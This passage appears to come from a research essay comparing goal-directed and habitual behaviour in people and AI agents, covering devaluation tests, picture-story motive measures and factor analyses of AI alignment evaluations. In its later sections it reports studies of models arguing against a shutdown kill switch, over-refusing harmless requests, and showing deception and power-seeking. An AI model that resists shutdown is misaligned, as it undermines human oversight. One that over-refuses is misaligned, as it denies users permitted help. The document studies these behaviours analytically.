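| 2 | 43 | Press keys for coins | Announce that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
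| 3A | 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | Eat one snack until full | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| 3B | 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | Eat one snack until full | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the valued one. In experiment 1A, after the electrode for one shock was removed, responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the shock that could still occur. Extra training made no clear difference. Experiment 1B gave weak statistical support for some effect of training, but the group with the most training was no less sensitive to devaluation than the group with the least.

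Molinero and colleagues tested whether contingency degradation would succeed where devaluation had failed. In their first experiment, 50 students practised with one signal for 24 two-minute blocks and another for 6. When waiting became better than pressing, the students cut their pressing from about 90% of the available seconds to 38% for the heavily practised signal, and from 88% to 36% for the other. They also found no effect of extra practice in two more experiments.

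Other laboratories repeated Tricomi's experiment and again found no effect of training. Two of these teams noticed that most people in both groups barely changed their responses after devaluation, and suggested that the task had created strong habits in a single day, which would explain why two more days of training made no difference.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or thought that more snacks meant a better score. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold that were worth money, then told participants that one of the pictures would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and 36 changed it less. Those 36 included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training, but only 12 of the 52 with three days. If one day of practice had already created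 strong habits, more practice should not have reduced them.

People who disliked the devalued outcome more also tended to change their responses more, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlations in the two earlier teams' data were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are too small to explain every case of persistence, but they make it hard to assume that people who persist have a habit.

*Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about some earlier evidence for human habits. It used alternative tests and found that people knew enough about the outcomes for this knowledge to have controlled their apparently habitual responses.

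People surely have habits, and there are signs of them even in the laboratory. In the study of the revaluation task, practice made people feel that they were responding more automatically, and those who felt this more also made more habitual slips. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act very quickly but in a goal-directed way when they had more time. A person may therefore have a strong habit and suppress it during an unhurried test. Laboratory practice may also be too short to form a new habit, which took people an average of 66 days in a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite.

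Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, looked for habits that people had formed at home. They gave participants a cover for their house key and replaced it with a different one several weeks later. People still wanted to open the door, but the familiar cover no longer marked the right key. Like blocking, this test changes the means but not the goal.

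Thousands of repetitions did not make the human participants less sensitive to the value of the outcome. A researcher with a factor model therefore cannot separate goals from habits simply by counting how often an agent has repeated each behaviour.

### Changing the goal of an AI agent

The nearest equivalent of devaluation for an AI agent is telling it to switch from one goal to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) instructed language-model agents first to minimise emissions and then to maximise profit. Most of the models often drifted from the new goal. The newer ones could correctly state it but still failed to pursue it effectively. In a longer version with 32 steps in the first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within ten steps of the switch.

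This looks like a rat pressing for food it no longer wants. But the agents also drifted in the first phase, before they had an old goal to abandon, so at least some of the failures probably had another cause.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more habit-like case. When an agent needed a key to open a door on a grid, it collected the key and reached its goal every time. But keys also influenced its behaviour on grids where they served no purpose. The authors suggest that the agent had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. Another possible explanation is that it had a second goal of collecting keys. A researcher could test between these explanations by penalising the agent for collecting keys and seeing whether it still did so.

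Researchers can copy AI agents exactly, which is a great advantage in experiments. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing an agent with an identical copy that hasn't had the same experience. They also warn that a language model may give a human-like response only because its training text describes how people respond. To check for this, they ask models from other developers to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't show whether the agent has the human process or is continuing a familiar kind of text. The same caution seems sensible for devaluation. An assistant that stops after reading "the papers are no longer needed" may value its results, or may have learned from text that assistants stop when people say this.

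### Combining blocking and devaluation

De Wit and colleagues point out that devaluation tests treat goals and habits as opposites, so less goal-directed control counts as more habit. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the response looks the same either way. They think many earlier results from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder may reflect weak control rather than unusually strong habits.

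Devaluation tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on the value of the end, and blocking tests whether the agent can turn to another means. An agent that knows only one means may pass the devaluation test and fail the blocking test, while an agent with a practised fallback may do the reverse, so it is worth running the tests both separately and together. The table gives the average number of papers from A, B and C, in that order, for three assistants. The fallback is a habit of querying B or C, with equal probability, after an error from A.

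| | The user wants the papers | The user no longer wants the papers |
|---|---|---|
| **A open** | Goal: 4, 4, 4<br>Habits: 4, 4, 4<br>Habits with fallback: 4, 4, 4 | Goal: 0, 0, 0<br>Habits: 4, 4, 4<br>Habits with fallback: 4, 4, 4 |
| **A blocked** | Goal: 0, 6, 6<br>Habits: 0, 4, 4<br>Habits with fallback: 0, 6, 6 | Goal: 0, 0, 0<br>Habits: 0, 4, 4<br>Habits with fallback: 0, 6, 6 |

With all the databases open and the papers still wanted, the three assistants behave identically. Blocking alone distinguishes the simple habits from the other two, while devaluation alone distinguishes the goal from both sets of habits. Doing both at once gives a different result for each assistant. That condition isn't enough, because an assistant that has crashed also delivers no papers. The researcher needs the other conditions to show that the assistant still works when someone wants the papers.

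These predictions assume that the goal assistant knows about both changes and can use B and C, and that the habit assistants have no practised response to devaluation. A programmer could add a rule that stops every routine when the user cancels a request, and an assistant with both this rule and the fallback would match the goal assistant in all four conditions. The rat experiments avoid this problem by using a change that is new to the animal. Before the test, Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever for a food they disliked, so they couldn't have learned to stop in that situation. A researcher could similarly make the papers worthless in a way that is new to the assistant, for example by letting it discover that the user already has printed copies.

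### Hommel's objection

The table treats goals and habits as different kinds of control. Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, argues that almost every action is both willed and habitual, and that nobody has a system for sorting actions into the two kinds. He thinks intentional and automatic processes mostly belong to different phases of the same action. Intention prepares the action, and automatic processes then carry out much of it. People also pursue several goals at once, so an action that seems to ignore one goal may serve another.

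In *GOALIATH*, Hommel treats goals as criteria for selecting among possible actions. Someone choosing lunch may want it to be tasty, cheap and quick, and has to compromise. He also warns that a goal may exist mainly in the observer's mind. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles whose sensors and motors are wired so that a light makes them move as if they had preferences. But Hommel doesn't conclude that goals are an illusion. He cites experiments in which people started an action faster when its expected effects were compatible with it, which suggests they had activated some representation of those effects before they moved.

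An assistant could easily be of the mixed kind that Hommel describes. Suppose its goal of getting papers turns three routines on and off, but each routine, once on, runs without checking its results. If the user no longer wants the papers, the assistant turns the routines off and delivers 0, 0 and 0. If A goes down, it delivers 0, 4 and 4. It therefore responds to devaluation like the goal assistant and to blocking like the habit assistant. Calling the whole assistant goal-directed or habitual would hide the most useful fact about it, that its goal determines whether it searches but not where.

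Hommel's objection is therefore a good reason not to sort agents into two types from one test. But the tests can still show which changes affect which part of an agent's behaviour, whatever we call the result. We can also distinguish habits from goals without assuming that anyone acts purely from one or the other. The professor at the closed door, as Wood and colleagues describe him, had both a habit and a goal.

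The tests can also distinguish between different mixtures. Suppose a second mixed assistant makes half its queries from habit and half because it wants the papers. It would average 0, 5 and 5 papers from the three databases with A blocked, and 2, 2 and 2 after devaluation. Hommel's kind of assistant would get 0, 4 and 4 with A blocked, and none after devaluation. Both would average 4, 4 and 4 with all three databases open and the papers still wanted.

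## What happened when psychologists measured human motives?

Psychologists have mostly studied human motives with passive data such as ratings, questionnaires and stories. They too have found behaviours that supposedly come from one motive but don't rise and fall together. In the 1940s, Else Frenkel-Brunswik explained this by arguing that one drive can show itself in opposite ways. From the 1970s, defenders of picture-story tests argued that expressing a motive temporarily satisfies it. Both explanations are possible, but neither line of research produced clear evidence of means substitution, because nobody blocked one means to see whether people switched to another.

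### Frenkel-Brunswik's nine drives

Frenkel-Brunswik worked in the University of Vienna's psychology department and fled to the United States in 1938. *Allowing for Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (Kranebitter and Gruber, 2022) describes her 1942 study, *Motivation and Behavior*, which covered 150 pupils at public schools in Oakland, California. Three judges who had known the pupils for more than four years rated each of them on nine drives: autonomy, social acceptance, achievement, recognition, abasement, aggression, succorance (the wish for help and care), control and escape. The judges rated the motive they thought lay behind a pupil's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, so two pupils who acted very differently could get the same rating.

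Frenkel-Brunswik averaged the three judges' ratings and correlated the averages with separate ratings of how the pupils behaved in social situations. She also collected the pupils' self-reports, stories and drawings.

Her central idea was that a drive has "alternative manifestations". A pupil with destructive tendencies might be aggressive or might show "exaggerated friendliness" instead. She traced the idea to her own psychoanalysis, and an earlier study of 40 of her Vienna colleagues had suggested something similar. Their self-descriptions often conflicted with those given by judges who knew them well. For example, people who lacked sincerity gave "sincerity under all conditions" as their guiding principle.

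### What her partial correlations could show

If aggression and friendliness are alternatives, they may not correlate positively even though both come from one drive. Frenkel-Brunswik therefore used partial correlations, which measure how two things vary together when a third is held constant. Kranebitter and Gruber report that she took these as empirical support for alternative manifestations. For aggressive behaviour *a*, friendliness *f* and the rated drive *d*, the formula is:

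r<sub>af·d</sub> = (r<sub>af</sub> − r<sub>ad</sub>r<sub>fd</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>ad</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>fd</sub>²))

Suppose each behaviour correlates at 0.5 with the rated drive (the numbers here are invented). The multiple correlation in the last column measures how well the two behaviours together predict the rating.

| Correlation between aggression and friendliness | Partial correlation, with the drive held constant | Multiple correlation with the drive |
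|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.79 |

The top row shows what a one-factor model predicts. The two behaviours have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which falls to zero when the drive is held constant. The bottom row shows what we would expect if the behaviours were alternative manifestations of the drive. Among pupils with equally strong drives, the more aggressive ones are less friendly, and a researcher who knows both behaviours can predict the drive much better than from either alone.

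But the judges could have produced this pattern themselves. Suppose there is no destructive drive, and aggression and friendliness are unrelated. A judge who believes that both are signs of destructiveness adds them up, with some random error, to get a rating. Each behaviour might then correlate at 0.5 with the rating, which gives the middle row of the table. The partial correlation is negative because, among pupils with the same rating, those who showed little aggression must usually have been very friendly. So a negative partial correlation may only reflect how the judges combined their clues, and these judges did infer the drives partly from behaviour. According to the encyclopedia entry *Frenkel-Brunswik, Else*, the ratings drew on a wide variety of observations and test results.

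Frenkel-Brunswik knew that judges might read drives into the pupils, so she checked whether the judges agreed and correlated each judge's personality with the ratings that judge gave. Averaging the three judges' ratings also reduces any bias peculiar to one judge, but not a bias they share. All three worked from the same list of drives, which she had distilled from psychoanalysis. If they had all learned that friendliness can hide hostility, they would have agreed whether or not it was true of these pupils. The stories and drawings could have been a more independent check, but Kranebitter and Gruber note that she left out much of this material.

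Even if the judges were right, alternative manifestations aren't necessarily means to the same end. A hostile pupil might flatter a rival to harm him later, in which case flattery and fighting are both means to harm. But the pupil might also be friendly to hide the hostility from himself, and that friendliness wouldn't help him do harm. To find out whether pupils substituted friendliness for fighting, someone would have had to stop them from fighting and see whether they became friendlier.

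### Her objection to factor analysis

Frenkel-Brunswik compared her drives to the factors that psychologists had found behind many different abilities, because in both cases a few unobserved causes account for a wide range of behaviour. But she objected that a latent variable "offers no way of handling the problem of alternative manifestations". According to Kranebitter and Gruber, the link between a latent variable and each behaviour is constant, whereas she wanted it to depend on the situation.

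Suppose, for example, that half of the pupils express destructiveness only through aggression and the other half only through friendliness. In each half, the drive correlates at 0.8 with the behaviour that expresses it and at 0 with the other. Across all the pupils, each behaviour correlates at 0.4 with the drive, but aggression and friendliness don't correlate with each other. A factor analyst who had only the two behaviours would find no common factor, even though one drive strongly affects every pupil.

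Her objection is narrower than the mathematical limits on factor models, and better statistics can partly address it. Schmidt (2022), in *Logical Positivism or Critical Theory*, argues that later latent-variable models can formalise many of her ideas, including causes that aren't measured directly. In one example from a 1996 German survey, ethnocentrism is an unobserved link between authoritarian attitudes and hostility to foreigners and Jews. But each survey answer still has the same loading for everyone, so this kind of model doesn't answer her objection. A model can let the loadings differ between situations if the researcher knows which situations matter and records them.

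She didn't give up factor analysis herself. Schmidt says that she and her fellow psychologists used it in developing the questionnaires for *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), their study of people drawn to fascism. They also revised the questionnaires by checking how well each item separated high scorers from low scorers. This is normal practice, but it tends to exclude alternative manifestations, because an item that describes how only some authoritarian people behave will separate the two groups less well, and researchers are more likely to drop it.

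### Measuring the need for achievement with stories

In the Thematic Apperception Test, which Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced in 1935, people look at pictures and write a story about each. *Measuring Needs With the Thematic Apperception Test* (Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens, 2002) explains how psychologists use it to measure the need for achievement, the motive to succeed. People usually get four to six pictures. They are told to be creative and given four questions to guide them, such as what led up to the scene and how it will end. One picture shows two men working on a machine. A story in which the men are determined to build the best machine in the country would show a concern with achievement.

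A trained coder gives −1 to a story unrelated to achievement and 0 to a doubtful one. A story clearly about achievement gets 1 point, plus 1 for each of ten further features the coder finds in it. The person's score is the total across all the pictures.

Coders usually agree well with one another. The trouble is that the pictures don't agree. Psychologists measure this with Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency. When all the pictures vary equally, alpha depends only on the number of pictures *k* and the average correlation *r* between them:

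alpha = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In a 1977 review, Stephen Fineman found a median alpha of 0.32. Doris Entwisle had concluded in 1972 that most values were below 0.30 or 0.40. With six pictures, an alpha of 0.32 means an average correlation between pictures of only about 0.07, so knowing that someone wrote about achievement for one picture is almost no help in predicting whether they will for the next. People's total scores were also unstable, with correlations of about 0.30 between test sessions.

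Critics thought a reliability of 0.32 nearly disqualified the test. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a true value and random error, and a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is 0.57. A longer test would in principle be more reliable, but reaching an alpha of 0.80 would take about 51 pictures of the same quality. People get tired after about six, and achievement scores may fall considerably after the fourth.

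Defenders had replies even before they turned to a theory of motivation. Charles P. Smith reported alphas between 0.50 and 0.60 in studies that used six or more well-chosen pictures and had high agreement between coders. David Winter and Abigail Stewart suspected that people changed their stories because the instructions asked for creativity. When they told people in the second session that they could repeat their earlier stories or write different ones, scores for the need for power became more stable. A later team couldn't replicate this.

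### How expressing a motive could satisfy it

John Atkinson and David Birch gave a deeper reply in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970). In their theory, a person has several tendencies to act and acts on the strongest. Cues in the surroundings strengthen a tendency, and acting on it weakens it. Runge, Lang and colleagues illustrate this with hunger in *Improving the Assessment of Implicit Motives Using IRT* (2018). A hungry person eats because the tendency to eat is stronger than any other. Eating weakens it, so the person does something else until hunger builds up again.

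If stories work the same way, someone who has just written about achievement is less likely to do so for the next picture. The motive then recovers, and stories about achievement alternate with stories about other things. The psychologist David McClelland called this the sawtooth effect.

A simplified version shows how badly it can affect alpha. Suppose each picture adds 1/2 to the achievement tendency of people with a strong motive and 1/3 to that of people with a weak one. Whenever the tendency reaches 1, the person writes an achievement story and the tendency drops back to 0. With 1 for an achievement story and 0 for any other, the possible records over six pictures are:

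| Motive | Possible records, depending on the tendency at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 010101 or 101010 | 3 |
| Weak | 001001, 010010 or 100100 | 2 |

The total score identifies everyone's motive without error. But if half of the people have a strong motive and every starting point is equally likely, scores on neighbouring pictures correlate at −0.71, because nobody writes two achievement stories in a row. Alpha is −5.8, which researchers would usually take to mean that the test is hopeless.

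Atkinson, Kenneth Bongort and L. H. Price took a more realistic approach in 1977 by simulating the full theory on a computer. Their simulated people differed in the strength of the achievement motive and responded to a series of pictures. The program recorded how long each person spent imagining achievement. The researchers could recover the differences in motive strength from the total times, even when the times for the separate pictures had little or no internal consistency. They called this a definitive theoretical refutation of the critics.

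The simulation refutes the general claim that a valid test must be internally consistent. But the programmers built the sawtooth mechanism into it, so it can't show that real people write stories this way. The correlations of about 0.30 between sessions are also a problem for this defence. In the simplified version above, each person would get the same total every time, however low alpha was. If satiation explains the low alpha and a person's motive is fairly constant, totals should correlate much more strongly than 0.30 between sessions. Runge and colleagues view the evidence more favourably and say that stability between sessions is higher than internal consistency, so the two sides also disagree about how large this problem is.

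### Three models of the same stories

Tuerlinckx and colleagues tested the mechanism on real stories from a 1957 national survey of Americans' mental health. Interviewers had shown one set of six pictures to 715 men and another to 904 women, with only one picture in both sets. They reduced each story's score to 1 if it concerned achievement and 0 if it didn't, which lost little information. Alpha was 0.25 for the men and 0.18 for the women.

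They compared three models of how people respond. In the basic model, the tendency *T* to write about achievement is the person's need θ plus the pull β of the picture:

T = θ + β  
P(achievement story) = exp(T) ÷ (1 + exp(T))

The dynamic model lets *T* also depend on the previous story. If writing about achievement satisfies the need, *T* should be lower after an achievement story than after any other story. When the researchers simulated data with a strong effect like this, 15% of people alternated perfectly over all six pictures, compared with 3% in the basic model.

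In the drop-out model, a picture engages a person's need for achievement only with probability π. Otherwise the person writes about something else, for reasons that have nothing to do with how strong the need is:

P(achievement story) = π × exp(T) ÷ (1 + exp(T))

The table compares the models by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The researchers also used each model to simulate 2,000 sets of stories and calculated alpha for each set. If a model is right, about half of the simulated alphas should be below the real one.

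| Model | AIC, men | AIC, women | Simulated alphas below the real one, men | Simulated alphas below the real one, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,808.2 | 3,960.0 | 2% | 0% |
| Dynamic | 2,810.1 | 3,957.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Drop-out, with a different π for each picture | 2,801.9 | 3,943.2 | 60% | 62% |
| Drop-out, with the same π for all pictures | 2,806.6 | 3,943.8 | 50% | 46% |

A general goodness-of-fit test didn't reject any of the models, but only the drop-out models explained why alpha was so low. Stories scored for the needs for power and affiliation gave the same result.

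The researchers also looked for satiation directly. In the men's data, the previous story had no statistically significant effect. In the women's data, one effect was significant. For two of the five transitions between pictures, which the model estimated jointly, an achievement story multiplied the odds of another by about 0.6. Tuerlinckx and colleagues concluded that there was no general satiation from one picture to the next.

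Assuming the same proportion (π) for every picture, about 66% of the men's stories and 62% of the women's reflected their need for achievement. Murray had guessed in 1943 that about 30% of stories reveal nothing personal. But the proportion varied greatly between pictures. A picture of two men at a machine engaged the need in every man, although only 28% wrote about achievement. A picture of two women preparing food engaged it in only 48% of women, and more than half of those women wrote about achievement.

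The drop-out model's explanation of low alpha is less comforting than the sawtooth's. Under this model, six pictures provide only about four informative stories, and nobody can tell which ones they are, so the total is a poor measure of the motive, much as the critics said. The model can't explain why people drop out. Some may simply describe the picture, while others may write about friendship because another motive is stronger at that moment.

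### Lang's model of competing motives

Tuerlinckx and colleagues modelled one motive at a time, reasoning that a single story can express several. In Jonas Lang's dynamic Thurstonian model, published in 2014, the needs for achievement, affiliation and power instead compete at each picture. The model is named after Louis Thurstone, who modelled a choice between options as a contest between fluctuating strengths. In Lang's model, the strength of each need depends on the person, the picture and chance, and the strongest need determines the response. A need also weakens after the person expresses it.

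Lang fitted the model to data from the same 1957 survey and then used the results to simulate new data. The simulated stories had alphas about as low as the real ones. Yet the model's estimates of the simulated people's motives had an average reliability of 0.74, or a correlation of about 0.86 with the true values. This result is much better for the test than what Tuerlinckx and colleagues found, but it holds only if real people respond as the model assumes.

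The model has also led to a change in the theory. Runge and colleagues report that Lang and a later team compared whether a motive weakens until the next picture, for two or three pictures, or for the rest of the test. In both studies, weakening for the rest of the test fitted best. The motive then never recovers while the person is writing, so its strength doesn't follow a sawtooth pattern. Lang suggested that recovery may take longer than Atkinson and Birch had thought.

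This may explain why Tuerlinckx and colleagues found so little satiation, since they looked only at the effect of the immediately preceding story. But a lasting reduction may not mean that the need is satisfied. Someone who has been told to be creative may avoid writing a second story on the same theme even if the motive is still strong. People may also tire of the task. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask some people to write freely and tell others, as Winter and Stewart did, that they may repeat themselves, then check whether the reduction is smaller when repetition is allowed.

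The later of the two studies, *Modeling Motive Activation in the Operant Motives Test* (2016), applied Lang's model to 633 people who took a newer test with more pictures and shorter answers. Runge and colleagues then used the model to compare 369 people from Cameroon, Germany and Costa Rica. They found signs that equally motivated people from different countries responded differently to three pictures, but no such signs for nine others. A picture that means different things to different people is another source of low consistency, unrelated to satiation.

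Others have tried to improve the reliability of these tests without settling how people respond. Scheffer, Klöppe and colleagues (2025), in *Using dynamic item response theory and machine learning*, combined a dynamic model with automated analysis of the language people use in the newer test. Gruber and Kreuzpointner, in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, instead added up each scoring category over all the pictures and treated these totals as the items of the test. Reliability was generally higher than when the pictures were the items. This makes sense if a motive rises and falls between pictures, because each total covers the whole series. But it can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Under the scoring rules for achievement described earlier, a story that isn't about achievement gets no points in any of the ten further categories, so the category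 totals would tend to rise and fall together even if the number of achievement stories a person wrote was mostly a matter of chance.

### Satiation, substitution and error

Satiation and means substitution are different processes, though both can make one behaviour less likely when another occurs. Satiation makes an agent do less because it has already got some of what it wanted, as when a research assistant stops after delivering twelve papers. An assistant that turns to database B when database A is down is substituting.

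Substitution and satiation can each occur without the other. An assistant whose goal is to collect as many papers as possible will switch to another database during an outage but will never have enough. A simple routine that pauses for an hour after each download will look satiated, but it won't switch databases when its own goes down. Goal systems theory is about substitution among means that share a goal, while Atkinson and Birch's theory is mainly about when people move from one goal to another.

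The picture-story dispute therefore provides mixed evidence about satiation rather than evidence about substitution. The pictures are successive occasions for the same activity, not different means to one end, and nobody prevented the participants from writing about achievement to see what they would do instead. In Lang's model, a shift from an achievement story to a story about friendship is a change of motive, whereas a person who was substituting would keep pursuing achievement in another way. Frenkel-Brunswik's aggressive and friendly pupils are closer to substitution, but her evidence depends on judges who may have supplied the connection themselves.

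Measurement error remains a serious alternative to both explanations. Suppose each picture score is mostly noise and correlates at only 0.27 with the person's motive. Six such pictures give an alpha of 0.32, the value Fineman found, without any satiation or substitution. The order of the pictures could help distinguish error from the sawtooth. If the pictures are equally good and the error is random, every pair correlates equally, whereas in the simplified sawtooth, neighbouring pictures correlate at −0.71 and pictures two places apart at +0.31.

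Measurement error also weakens correlations between different behaviours. If two behaviours truly correlate at 0.6 but each is measured with a reliability of 0.32, the expected correlation is 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19. Researchers should therefore check how reliably each behaviour was measured before attributing a weak correlation to substitution. Independent random errors can shrink a positive correlation toward zero, but they can't make the expected correlation negative, so a clearly negative correlation in a large sample needs another explanation.

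## What have factor analyses of AI behaviour found?

Factor studies of AI systems have also mostly used passive data, and several from 2026 found factors that replicate well. Before treating such a factor as a goal, we need to know whether the tests offered several means to the same end, whether researchers blocked any of them, and whether a trained response style could produce the same factor.

### One general factor across 24 models

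Petrova and Burden make the most ambitious claim, that alignment is a single construct comparable to general intelligence in people. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and protecting privacy. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points this out, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too. If the model still objects, the user says they raised $2 million for an earlier company. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

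The researchers averaged each model's scores on each behaviour and ran a principal component analysis on the 24 × 37 table of averages. Their "general factor" is the first component.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first component | 60.2% |
| Variance explained by the second component | 7.8% |
| Share of correlations between behaviours that are positive | 95.3% |
| Average correlation between behaviours | 0.54 |
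| Cronbach's alpha | 0.978 |
| Correlation of the first component with a capability index (19 models) | 0.72 |

Most of the indicators that Petrova and Burden cite reflect the same high average correlation between behaviours, so agreement among the indicators adds little support to their argument that the structure is probably robust. With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, the formula for alpha gives 37 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component would explain 55% of the variance. The high average correlation still needs an explanation.

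Capability is probably part of the answer. The component and the index correlate at 0.72, so they share 52% of their variance. But with only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.39 to 0.88, which puts the shared variance between about 16% and 78%.

Developers also differ in how much safety training they do, and more training probably improves many scores at once. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may come from developers applying similar training to many objectives. Some of the behaviours also overlap. For example, "deception" and "strategic deception" correlate at 0.93.

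The judge could also contribute. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, and judges from two other companies ranked the responses similarly. But the judge and the humans often gave different reasons for their scores, and they rarely agreed on which failures had occurred. If judges and people all favour a certain writing style, a model with that style will score higher on every behaviour.

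*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker pattern among OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between alignment evaluations was 0.107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. We would expect this if differences between developers produce much of Petrova and Burden's factor. But OpenAI's evaluations also varied more in format and grading, which could have weakened the correlations.

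In an experiment, the OpenAI team replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than one trained for as long on the usual data. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

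This supports Petrova and Burden's suggestion that training on one behaviour may improve others. It also shows how a general factor could arise, because models that received different amounts of such training would differ on many behaviours at once. The training might have created a goal of benefiting people or a broad set of careful habits, and either could produce the same factor.

### The self-preservation exception

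Self-preservation is the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with high general alignment show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring rules imply the opposite. In an example from their appendix, a user tells the model about a kill switch that can terminate it and asks whether it would want the switch removed. A model that clearly supports keeping the switch scores 5, and one that argues against human oversight scores 1.

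A high score on "self-preservation" therefore means that the model accepts being shut down, so the negative loading means that models with high general scores accept it slightly *less*. The paper's interpretation would be right if the researchers had reversed these scores before the analysis, but they don't mention doing so.

The loading is too small for its sign to matter much. The first component explains only 0.113², or 1.3%, of the variance in the self-preservation scores. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for the loading runs from about −0.49 to +0.30. The strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour is only −0.26, and chance often produces correlations of that size in a sample this small.

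The lack of a relationship between self-preservation scores and the other scores isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because the self-preservation scores could be noisy, or each developer could have trained its models to give a particular answer about shutdown.

It is also not evidence that the models lack such a goal. All 24 might want to keep running equally strongly, which no component could show. A model with that goal might also endorse the kill switch because it expected its developer to retrain a model that objected. In the kill-switch scenario, the model only gives an opinion and has no way to prevent a shutdown, let alone two ways it could switch between.

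### Negative correlations from refusing too much

Another 2026 study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, did find strong negative correlations. It estimated how well 134 models did on eight safety benchmarks, allowing for differences between the questions. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard.

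These correlations arise because a model that refuses almost anything alarming gains points on the first two benchmarks and loses them on the third, not because of substitution. They also satisfy the sign rule, since reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes all three correlations positive. The researchers call the underlying factor "refusal strictness", which sounds much more like a response style than a goal.

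Personality questionnaires offer a way to measure such styles. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a questionnaire with items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If *θ* is the trait and *b* is this response bias, the covariance between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item is:

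Cov(forward, reverse) = variance of *b* − variance of *θ*

Across the five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

A model with good judgment refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, while an overly strict model refuses both. Suppose one benchmark scores models on refusing harmful requests and another scores them on answering harmless ones. If judgment and strictness are independent, affect both scores equally strongly, and are the only things that affect them, a correlation of −0.7 between the scores would mean that strictness accounts for 85% of the differences between models' scores. This is only a rough illustration, because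 real scores also contain noise.

Petrova and Burden scored 37 behaviours, but none was a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Their rubric reserves the top score for responses that are also helpful, so blanket refusal shouldn't earn it. But because no behaviour directly penalises excessive caution, it is hard to tell how much of their general factor is strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in their data and fitted poorly. They preferred three factors, which explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness in their data.

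A factor can also replicate well without reflecting what models do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked 25 models to rate themselves on statements about tendencies such as adding disclaimers or refusing too often. Five factors appeared almost identically in both halves of the data, but the self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. This result concerns self-reports rather than conversations scored by a judge, but it shows that replication alone doesn't establish what a factor measures.

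### Many versions of the same model

A study that compares models from different companies can't easily separate the effects of size, training data and company policy. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead made many versions of one model and treated them as the population. Each version was an attempt to change one of 24 traits through instructions, examples in the prompt, training on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A language-model judge then rated every version on all the traits.

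They repeated this with three models. The factor analysis covered 19 traits and between 73 and 89 versions of each model, and it found three factors:

| Factor | Strongest positive loadings | Negative loadings of at least 0.4 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) | None |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
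| 3 | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) | None |

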